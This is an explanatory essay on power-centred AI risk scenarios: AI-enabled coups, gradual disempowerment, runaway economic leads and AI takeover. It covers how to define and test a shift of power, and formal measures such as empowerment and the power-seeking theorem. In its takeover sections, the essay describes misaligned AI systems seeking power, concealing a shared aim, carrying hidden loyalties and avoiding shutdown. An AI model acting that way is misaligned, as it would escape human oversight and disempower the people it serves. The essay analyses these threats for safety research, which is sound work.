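# Whether power-centred scenarios of AI risk can be formally defined and tested against history

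## What power-centred scenarios of AI risk claim

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model describes the steps by which something could lead to serious harm. Writing down the steps lets other people assess how likely each one is and look for a place to interrupt the chain. Some threat models begin with something dangerous that an AI system can do. Others focus on who ends up able to decide and enforce outcomes, whether a few people, one state or AI systems themselves. Two short stories illustrate the difference.

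A capability-centred threat model starts from something an AI system can do. A developer can test for that ability and set a level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. In one such scenario, a person who wants to kill on a huge scale lacks the training to engineer a virus, an AI system supplies the expertise, and the virus gets out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, and argues that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infects. How much AI adds to the danger today is unclear, partly because anyone making such a weapon still faces practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

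In the other story, AI lets a ruler do without soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow them. A ruler who replaces the army and the civil service with loyal machines no longer faces that risk. The danger is that nobody remains who could refuse an order, even if the machines are no cleverer than the conscripts they replace and work exactly as their operators intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly includes the possibility that AI works as intended among the dangers of concentrated power. A threat model of this sort is power-centred because its central event is a lasting change in who can decide or enforce outcomes.

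The two kinds of threat model overlap, since the ruler needs capable machines too. But testing the machine alone would not show how close the danger is, because that also depends on who commands the machine, who else has one, and which human jobs it has taken over.

### Four scenarios

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, summarises the case for worrying about such coups in *AI-enabled coups*. (1) AI systems come to surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. (2) A few people gain control of those systems. A head of state might have military AI built to obey one person; the chief executive of an AI company might give its systems a hidden loyalty that each generation of AI passes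 to the next; or a handful of insiders might keep the best systems for themselves. (3) The group uses the systems to seize the state. It may need only a fraction of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. (4) Strikes and civil disobedience put little pressure on the new rulers, because AI does the strikers' work. Even a fully successful coup captures only one state, though. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so the path from seizing one government to controlling the future might be long.

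Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, and it does not require anyone to plot it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the case for this risk in six claims. (1) Economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. (2) They serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and shopping, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. (3) As AI takes over the labour and thought, both of these influences weaken. (4) Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. (5) Problems in one system spread to others, as when firms that profit from automation spend the profits on shaping the law. (6) Eventually, people can no longer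 command resources or influence outcomes.

That argument rests mainly on these systems' dependence on people, which can be measured in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has accounted for around 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think human influence could gradually disappear while growth statistics look excellent. In their milder version, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the harsher one, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford them.

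A state or company might also come to dominate through a technological lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough to permit complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and the obvious route to one is military. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explores an economic route that requires no attack on anyone. (1) One country leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, and then automates physical work too. (2) It invests its output in more machine labour, which raises output again, so growth speeds up as the economy grows. (3) Once it produces more than half of world output, it can outgrow everyone else combined. (4) It stops the others from copying its technology. (5) It claims resources that nobody yet controls, above all solar energy in space,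 which makes its temporary lead permanent. Davidson mainly doubts step 4, because copying is easier than inventing and the country's own firms would want to sell abroad. A company would find it harder to outgrow the world. If it had $1 trillion of factories and machines and nine months before rivals caught up, that stock would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson judged this plausible but unlikely, and in a later edit thought it somewhat less far-fetched.

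In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own ends. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the argument as six premises, with a rough probability for each, and 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* is a more recent version. Combined, the two make roughly the following argument. (1) People become able to build AI systems that plan towards long-term goals, and have strong incentives to do so. (2) Developers cannot reliably control which goals emerge from training, so some systems turn out misaligned (they pursue aims that nobody intended) but still look attractive to deploy. (3) Survival and extra resources help with almost any long-term goal, so these systems seek power. (4) They grow strong enough to disempower humanity. For example, a workforce might consist of hundreds of millions of copies of a single system, all sharing an aim that the original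 concealed. (5) Humanity never recovers its position. There is little direct evidence for step 3 so far. 80,000 Hours reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of systems seeking long-term power. *Loss of control* treats this as only limited reassurance, because such behaviour might appear only in later systems, which could also be better at hiding it.

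### Who ends up with power, and whether anyone sought it

Davidson points out that a coup and an AI takeover follow three similar steps. First, humanity develops superhuman AI. Second, in a takeover, that AI is misaligned and power-seeking, while in a coup, a small group controls it. Third, the AI seizes power, either for itself or for the group. The second step determines who gains power, but many of the same defences apply to both scenarios: audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security against insiders who might tamper with training.

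The likeness also makes human and AI takeovers hard to tell apart. In the discussion below Davidson's post, one commenter imagined a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader in place for a while because this is useful in international politics. The leader believes the coup succeeded. This case may be realistic because, according to another remark in the thread, someone attempting such a coup cannot easily use people to monitor the AI systems, since most people oppose the plan, and so has to trust the systems.

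Hadshar, who also works at Forethought, drew a grid that treats such cases as expected. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* she sorts outcomes by whether humans or AIs end up with power, and by whether someone seeks that result or it emerges without anyone seeking it. The four scenarios fit the grid roughly like this:

| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
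| Someone seeks it | AI-enabled coup; a state that deliberately protects its technological lead | AI takeover |
| Nobody seeks it | Wealth and control of information drift to the few who own AI | Gradual disempowerment |

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and sees little use in drawing strict boundaries between the cells. The technological-lead scenario, for example, belongs in the bottom row if growth alone carries a country past its rivals, but Davidson's conclusion that the leader would have to work hard to prevent copying places it in the top row. The bottom-left cell gets the least attention, perhaps because it involves no wrongdoer. Yet Hadshar argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that growing inequality and people's declining ability to understand the world could be just as dangerous as a deliberate power grab.

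The rows separate deliberate concentrations of power from unintended ones, and either kind can be fast or slow. Hadshar gives two examples. A cabal of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to slide a democracy into dictatorship, which is slow but entirely deliberate. Or companies might release superhumanly persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, because each fears falling behind, and wreck public judgement within months without any of them wanting that. A commenter objected that every system that survives seeks power in some sense, so the bottom row is empty. Hadshar replied that the test is whether some actor is consciously trying to bring the concentration about. She admitted that the idea is still messy, but it is usable because investigators can look for a plan.

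She also distinguishes a power shift from a power concentration, which matters more for measurement. A power shift is a change in who holds power, and it is a power concentration only if far fewer actors hold most of the power afterwards. An AI takeover or a gradual disempowerment could end with power spread across a great many AI systems. Someone who tracked only the share of wealth or force held by the top few could miss that outcome completely.

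To explain what drives these scenarios, Hadshar reconstructs a view she credits to Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. On this view, the world is already unequal, but checks limit power. Some are formal, such as courts and elections. Others exist because money and military force are spread among rivals, and some are softer, such as access to information. AI could make some actors so fast and capable that these checks no longer constrain them, and losing one check makes the others easier to remove.

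### Three tests

Anyone who wants to base a policy on one of these scenarios first needs to know whether it is coherent enough to say what would count as its happening. 80,000 Hours illustrates extreme power concentration with an invented company, Apex AI, whose executives never openly seize anything. Between 2029 and 2035, their AI systems come to draft the proposals, weigh the options and filter the information that reaches a powerful government council, until every major decision goes the executives' way. There is no obvious date on which power changes hands. Without some way to identify such a change, a legislature cannot say what it is forbidding and an official cannot tell whether a safeguard has worked. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, proposes a three-part definition (AI lets a few actors acquire power, they disempower a majority, and the result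 becomes entrenched), partly to give policymakers a shared language and a way to find points of intervention.

The puzzle about the coup leader who fronts for the machines also matters in practice. Davidson wrote that coups would be worth working on even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. A commenter replied that, on those numbers, a human takeover that prevented an AI takeover might be very good news. Settling that argument requires a way to tell whether a given coup would be a human or an AI takeover. Besides defining the change in power, an account of catastrophe must also explain, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

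The next test is whether someone can write the scenario as a model whose conclusions follow from stated assumptions. Davidson's argument about growth shows what this buys. Suppose that a country's output starts at Y₀ and after time t has reached

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment then works out as kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the leader's share of world output climbs towards the whole. (Taken literally, output becomes infinite at a finite date, so the formula can describe only a stretch of history.) With the argument in this form, the weak point is easy to find. The formula treats each country as sealed off from the rest. If countries trade, the thing that grows is the trading bloc, and the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would fall behind a bloc of everyone else. Forethought's conclusion therefore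 needs the further assumption that the leader, or its bloc, already has more than half.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) argues that debates about AI leads often rest on competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a passing lead from a self-reinforcing one. Governments that guess wrong can overreact to a lead that would have faded, or fail to act while a lasting one forms. Sytsma models the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware. The gaps close under some assumptions and compound under others, and the remedy depends on the cause. A follower can delay or avoid dominance that builds up through reinvestment, but can do little once AI is rapidly improving AI. These results all depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that AGI can perfectly substitute for human labour.

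Then there is history, and whether it bears out the causal claims. The coup scenario leans on the claim that rulers have had to share power because they needed people to enforce their orders. The disempowerment scenario extends this to whole economies and cultures. The technological-lead scenario has to contend with a record that seems to point the other way: the companion post to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, opens with Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, both of which eroded as others caught up. (AI takeover depends more on how training shapes AI systems, and here the past has less to offer.)

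The causal claim matters to policymakers because it determines which remedy could work. If leads fade unaided, controls on technology exports may delay rivals only briefly, at considerable cost. If leads compound, Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. The right remedy also depends on why citizens have influence over the state. If they keep it mainly through law and custom, stronger constitutions might protect them after AI has taken their jobs. If they keep it because the state needs their work and taxes, a constitution may not hold for long once that need is gone. History can help decide between these claims, but only up to a point, because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, no society has ever been able to do without human labour and thought.

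## Defining power and a catastrophic shift of power

In the invented Apex AI case, the executives never order anyone to do anything, and the council they steer goes on voting. Whether they have power over it depends on what counts as power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl warned that because so many people have wanted a word for power, it is tempting to assume the word refers to a single thing that researchers can study.

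The sociologist Max Weber took power to be the chance that people can carry out their own will even when others resist. On Dahl's account, A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would otherwise have left undone. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* files both under "distributive power", meaning who has power over whom. Dahl also turned his account into a measure, which William Riker discusses in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964):

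M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A tries to make B do it, and p₂ is the probability if A doesn't try. Suppose an official signs 90% of the arrest warrants that a minister demands, and would have signed 20% of them anyway. The minister's power over that decision is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. p₂ is hard to estimate because nobody observes what the official would have done without the minister's demand.

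Both accounts concern power over other people, as distinct from power-to, which is the capacity to do things whether or not anyone else has to give way. Adam Bales uses this distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to separate three ways people could lose out to AI. Domination means living under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can occur without another. For example, a well-fed population with a pleasant social life may have no say in where its society is heading.

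The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. The most visible is winning an open dispute, such as a vote. The second is keeping an issue off the agenda, so that no vote takes place. The deepest is shaping what people believe and want, so that they see nothing to dispute. The Apex executives control the agenda and shape beliefs, since their systems determine which options and facts reach the council. Dahl's measure can cover this in principle, because hiding an option changes what the council does. But p₂ then depends on what the councillors would have wanted if nobody had filtered their information, which is far harder to estimate than whether someone would have signed a warrant. So people's contentment is weak evidence that they still have power, and also weak evidence that someone has misled them, since people sometimes agree with their leaders for good reasons.

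The historical sociologist Michael Mann sorted power by its source: ideological, economic, military or political. People can convert one kind into another, as when a rich businessman backs a politician, but the four stay surprisingly separate. A senior police official may command thousands of officers and be neither rich nor admired. This separation gives everyone else some protection, because whoever controls the army still has to bargain with whoever controls the money. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI replaces human labour, thought and participation, citizens lose leverage in several such areas at once. They would then have little leverage in one area to help them defend their position in another.

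### A definition in three parts

Building on Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. This is a form of power-to, with power over other people as a special case. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables "a single actor or small group of actors" to acquire power, those actors use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the resulting order becomes entrenched, so that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

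They list several mechanisms under each part, without claiming that the lists are complete or that the items never overlap:

| Part | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Unequal access to software | One lab or country builds up a lead gradually, gains it suddenly through AI that improves itself, or takes it at a stroke by hacking, hidden loyalties or force |
| | Unequal access to hardware | A few companies or countries control the chips and data centres |
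| | Unequal advantage from AI | An actor combines AI with something else it has, such as a government's security services or a developer's grip on the market |
| Disempowerment | Political | Coups, democratic backsliding, corporate capture of public bodies, surveillance and targeted repression |
| | Economic | Workers lose their income, a few developers capture the gains, or one country outgrows the rest |
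| | Coercive and military | Automated enforcement at home, or weapons and intelligence that cancel out rivals' defences |
| | Epistemic and ideological | Control over what people know and believe, through censorship, persuasion and curated information |
| Entrenchment | Unitary leadership | Loyal AI replaces the generals, officials or directors who could have removed a leader |
| | Human redundancy | People can no longer bargain with their work, spending, military service or cooperation |
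| | Entrenched superiority | A lead in AI that feeds on itself leaves no rival able to mount a challenge |
| | Values lock-in | Values built into AI systems outlast the leader's death and changes in public opinion |
| | Technological dependency | Society cannot function without the AI systems, or the alternatives disappear |

The four kinds of disempowerment closely match Mann's four sources. The entrenchment mechanisms are the most useful part of the list, because each of the first four corresponds to a way leaders have lost power in the past.

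Some of the conditions for acquisition already exist. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Yet none of these companies can dictate terms to most of humanity. A high market share shows that an actor controls something other people need, but not what the actor could make them do or whether a government could stop it.

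### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues define the loss of power by its effects on the people who lose it. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people might live well on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income while labour's share of output falls towards zero and their influence over the economy shrinks. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.

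People can lose relative power even as their absolute power grows, as some invented figures show. Suppose people direct $95 of every $100 of spending and AI systems direct the other $5. Human-directed spending then grows by 3% a year and AI-directed spending by 30%. After 20 years, people direct about $172 of spending, 80% more than before, but AI systems direct about $950, so the human share has fallen from 95% to 15%.

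On the same figures, relative disempowerment could become absolute through competition for land. The supply of land can't grow much, unlike the supply of manufactured goods. If people and AI systems spend similar fractions of their budgets on land, people end up with around 15% of it. Whether they go hungry depends on how much land they need, how efficiently they use it, and whether the law lets AI systems bid for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe another route to absolute disempowerment. As human customers become a smaller part of the market, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains that serve them.

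None of this specifies how long the loss would last. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), use "lock-in" to mean that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or a path that leads to one. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, and find two mechanisms most plausible. One is AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, digital enforcers can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an original version to check that their goals have not drifted. The other is the division of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because of the distances between them, so whoever settles them first could keep them.

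Power that looks short-lived at first can also lead to lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses that time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and gets AGI before those twenty years are up.

They also resist defining catastrophe by a sharp cutoff. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. The expected value of the future would be 95% of what it could be with the world government and 99% without it. Someone who sought only to minimise the risk of catastrophe would choose the world government, despite its lower expected value. Likewise, a government that looks only for "severe" disempowerment could overlook a mild but permanent loss of influence.

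### Four test cases

A present-day dictatorship does not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, and this seems right. Today's dictators may use AI for surveillance, but most came to power without it, and they still depend on human supporters and eventually die. Stead and Hobbs regard such regimes as a familiar form of power concentration that already causes severe harm. Their wording is ambiguous, though, because "a majority of people" could mean most people in a country or most people on Earth. Their introduction refers to global disempowerment, but if the phrase means most people on Earth, a dictator who used AI to make one country's regime permanent would fall outside the definition, since no country contains most of the world's population. If it means most people in a country, a dictator who did this in even a very small country would count.

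Suppose next that a company runs most of the economy and shares its profits with everyone. Incomes rise, so people have more power-to and nobody is incapacitated. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a similar world, in which people go along with events because they are getting rich while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes. That would be severe political disempowerment by most standards, and it would satisfy the definition if the arrangement were also entrenched. But a company could share its profits and stay out of politics. The two cases differ in whether people could keep their payments after voting against the company's wishes. People have a right to the payments, rather than an allowance the company can cut off, only if a court could force the company to pay.

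The definition fits less well when many AI systems hold power and no small group is in charge. Almost everyone could be permanently disenfranchised, and the outcome would still fail the "small group" clause. In Hadshar's terms, it would be a power shift without a power concentration. The clause could still apply if AI systems counted as a single actor. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, but this describes the systems' role and does not imply that they share a will. "Enterprises" are also one category in this scheme, and all the world's companies are not a small group. Bales also notes that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another. A hundred million copies of one model with the same aim might be one actor or a hundred million.

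Stead and Hobbs set out to define concentration, so leaving this case out is not a mistake, but it would be if a legislature adopted their wording as its definition of AI catastrophe. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoid the problem because their definition does not depend on how many people gain power. They define the harm as damage to a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them through accountable institutions.

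The last case is a ruler who could dominate everyone but chooses not to. An AI army obeys this ruler alone, but the courts, newspapers and elections carry on as before. Stead and Hobbs hold that power must "actually be exercised" in a way that disempowers others before it causes harm, so this ruler falls outside their definition. Philip Pettit, a leading theorist of freedom in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, would disagree. On his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any moment and the slave couldn't stop him. People under the restrained ruler would be unfree for the same reason. Hadshar also leans this way in the announcement of her 80,000 Hours profile, where she describes the risk as a small group amassing "huge amounts of unchecked power", whether or not the group uses it.

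One argument for counting power only when it is used is that many governments already have armies that could crush their citizens, and a definition that counted every such army would include too many countries. Pettit's view avoids this problem without requiring use, because it counts an army only if nothing forces those who control it to respect other people's interests. Soldiers who might refuse an order are a check of this kind, and the AI army removes it. Policymakers also have reason not to wait until the ruler acts, since by then nobody may be able to respond. However, the case is hard to detect. Dahl's measure, M, is well defined for an order that the ruler never gives, but nobody can estimate it by watching what the ruler does. An investigator would have to inspect the army's chain of command.

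### Objections

One objection is that nobody can confirm that a change is irreversible, even long afterwards, because a regime that has lasted a century may still fall next year. MacAskill and Assadi's wording partly answers this, since "extremely unlikely" is a probability and people can estimate probabilities in advance. In the simplest model, a regime has the same chance h of ending in any year, and its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. A regime with h at 2% has a 13% chance of lasting a century, and one with h at 0.1% has a 90% chance. Saying that a regime has become entrenched then means that h has fallen. To find out why it fell, Stead and Hobbs's list suggests checking whether generals can still remove the leader, whether strikes still hurt the regime, and whether a foreign rival could still defeat it. The answer is only partial because every regime in the historical record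 depended on people, so nobody knows what h would be for one that did not.

Bales raises a different problem, which is that AI systems could gain power without humans losing any. Arguments for AI takeover usually conclude that AI systems would seek power in Carlsmith's sense, roughly whatever helps with a wide range of goals. This is power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich while patients get healthier. Only gains in power over others require someone else to lose. So anyone who infers "humans will lose power" directly from "AI systems will gain power" is using "power" in two senses.

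Bales then looks for sound ways to make the connection. AI systems might seek power over humans to use our labour or to stop us interfering. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that people have become useless and harmless to them. The argument also works best if AI systems gain more from force than from trade, which is far from certain because people would resist and might find AI allies of their own. Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need, or make the world less habitable for them. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but large-scale incapacitation becomes likely mainly if some systems have goals so broad that no amount of resources satisfies them. Humans might even keep Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People would then have no say over most of civilisation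 but would still run a flourishing society of their own.

Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly easily from extreme assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative and the matter is unsettled. His analysis is compatible with Stead and Hobbs's definition, which already treats acquiring power and disempowering others as separate steps. It is more relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. If AI systems direct a larger share of the economy, humans must direct a smaller one, which is relative disempowerment. Showing that absolute disempowerment would also occur requires a further argument about land, energy or force.

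Ryan Greenblatt objected to gradual disempowerment as a whole, writing that he could not hold in his head a coherent model that both made sense to him and matched the original paper's claims, though he might be missing something. He was commenting on a list of research projects on the subject, published in 2025 by Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and others. Greenblatt had just written *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), where he doubted that all humans would lose power but found it quite plausible that a smaller group would concentrate it. He thought the problem would mostly disappear if everyone had a loyal AI representative to help them use the power they already have.

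Part of his difficulty may come from the paper's wording. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". Suppose a few owners of AI companies get everything they want and everyone else gets nothing. The economy still serves some humans very well, so it is unclear whether this is a stage of gradual disempowerment, an example of it, or a rival outcome. Greenblatt finds the version with concentrated power believable, but the paper's main claim is about humanity as a whole.

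Douglas conceded that the paper's explanation was imperfect. He wrote that some readers took its main claim to be that competition will become much more dangerous to humans after AGI. He thinks this leaves out a good deal, including technologies that lead people to harm themselves when no competitor benefits. Critics commenting on Greenblatt's post attacked the idea of AI representatives. One asked what such a representative could do for a worker outclassed by robots, with nothing left to bargain with. Another pointed out that a citizen with one modest AI adviser might face a government running tens of thousands of better ones.

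The scenario still seems coherent after these exchanges, since each step can be stated clearly and the spending example above contains no contradiction. But its supporters have left a crucial step unexplained. People who no longer work may still own shares and cast votes, and supporters have to explain why those shares and votes would become ineffective. Douglas acknowledges this when he notes that many existing models simply assume that property rights hold. He expects that they won't hold by default, while some of his critics expect that people can keep pace by investing, much as they now do through index funds. They disagree about how institutions behave, so evidence can help settle the question.

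### What a testable definition needs

For evidence to bear on a claim that power has shifted, the definition has to settle several matters in advance:

- **Whose power, over which decisions.** "Most people" needs a named population, and "outcomes" needs a list, such as taxation, policing and war.
- **Losers and winners separately.** The definition should first establish who has lost influence, and only then whether a few people, one state or many AI systems gained it.
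- **Share and level.** People's share of control and their ability to meet their needs can move in opposite directions, so each needs its own measure and its own threshold for "severe". Formal measures exist both for the goals a person can reach and for who can settle a group's decision.
- **Capacity and use.** An investigator should record what the powerful could do unchecked, as well as what they have done.
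- **Duration.** "Irreversible" should become a probability of recovery within a stated number of years, backed by an account of which ways out remain open.
- **The part AI played.** There has to be some reason to think that the change would not have happened, or would not have lasted, without AI.

A claim that met these conditions might be that, within ten years of AI taking over most government work in a country, more than half of its adults can no longer change decisions on tax, policing or war by voting, suing, striking or refusing to serve, and forecasters put the chance of them regaining that ability within 50 years below 5%. The claim would be false if the government then lost an election over one of those decisions and left office.

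## Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

Several groups of researchers measure the power of an agent (a person, or a machine that chooses actions) by how many goals it could achieve from its current situation. By this measure of power-to, a person in a corridor with ten unlocked doors has more power than a person in a corridor with one, because the first can reach more places, whatever either wants. If the measure worked for whole populations, it could show how much influence people had lost without anyone first having to find out what they wanted.

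The measures share a few terms. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as where a person is in a building and which doors are locked. An action is something the agent can do in that state, like turning a handle, and each action makes some next states more likely than others. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state the agent might be in, such as "take the lift, unless it is broken, in which case take the stairs".

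### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the oldest of these measures, empowerment, in 2005. They wanted to capture "how much control or influence" an agent has, in the words that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes from them. Their idea was to treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing its next n actions, and later receives whatever its sensors pick up:

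Empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ; O)

Here A₁…Aₙ are the actions, O is the observation that follows, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions, so the result is the capacity of the channel from actions to observation. If nothing happens by chance, this capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. A person who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits, but has 0 bits if all ten doors in the corridor open onto the same room. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that only potential influence counts, so the measure does not depend on whether the agent uses its options.

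The empowerment formula does not include the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot chooses between two ways of treating a person who has four possible goals and three steps to act. In the first, the robot blocks all four goals and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing, but the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or stay put. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first option, even though it leaves the person unable to reach any of their goals.

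### POWER and the power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals back in. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number for how good it is. V*(s) is the most reward that an agent could collect starting from state s if it played perfectly, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. They then average over many reward functions:

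POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which its choices can't affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off machine stays in one state forever and collects the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the average value of r, which is 1/2. A machine that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state will take the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three such options, the average is 3/4. Each extra option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

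The theorem concerns what optimal agents tend to do, and its proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the road to the left leads to one resting place and the road to the right leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of the left-hand place with that of one of the right-hand places makes right better. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the right as favour the left. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this, in which one set of options contains a copy of another. One version covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. If such an agent has four places to end up, one of them being shutdown, there are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among them, and shutdown comes out best in only six. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of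 places to end up, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's score.

The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, an agent that always acts optimally, and an environment with the right symmetries. "Most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, though designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also show that an option that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

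The bigger limitation for power-centred scenarios is that the theorem concerns a single agent. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others. The theorem therefore supports the claim that AI systems would gain power-to, but it does not show that humans would lose power as a result, which is the step Bales questioned.

Perfect play is also a strange standard for people. Some policy available to you would pick the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't give you the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that replaces the perfect policy with the best one the agent knows.

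### Counting what people can really achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build such limits in from the start. They wanted a quantity that an AI system could safely try to increase, and their robot never guesses what anyone actually wants. It scores a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals g the person might have, V(g) is the chance of reaching g, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1.

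The robot estimates V in two stages. First it predicts what the person would do to reach g. The person acts partly from habit and makes mistakes, may be wrong about what other people will do, and expects the worst from the robot except where it has made a commitment. Then the robot works out how often those actions would succeed, given its own plans and its best model of everyone else.

Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, the scores work out like this:

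| What the person can do | Sum of V² | W |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any of four outcomes for sure | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
| Choose either of two outcomes for sure | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and four outcomes are equally likely | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

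With ζ = 1, the choice between coin tosses would score 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, it would score no better than having no choice at all, which seems too low, since the person does affect what might happen.

Because people make mistakes, giving them more options can reduce their power. If β measures how dependably someone picks the right option from a menu, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options beyond that number.

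Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, with one robot and one person behind a locked door. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go.

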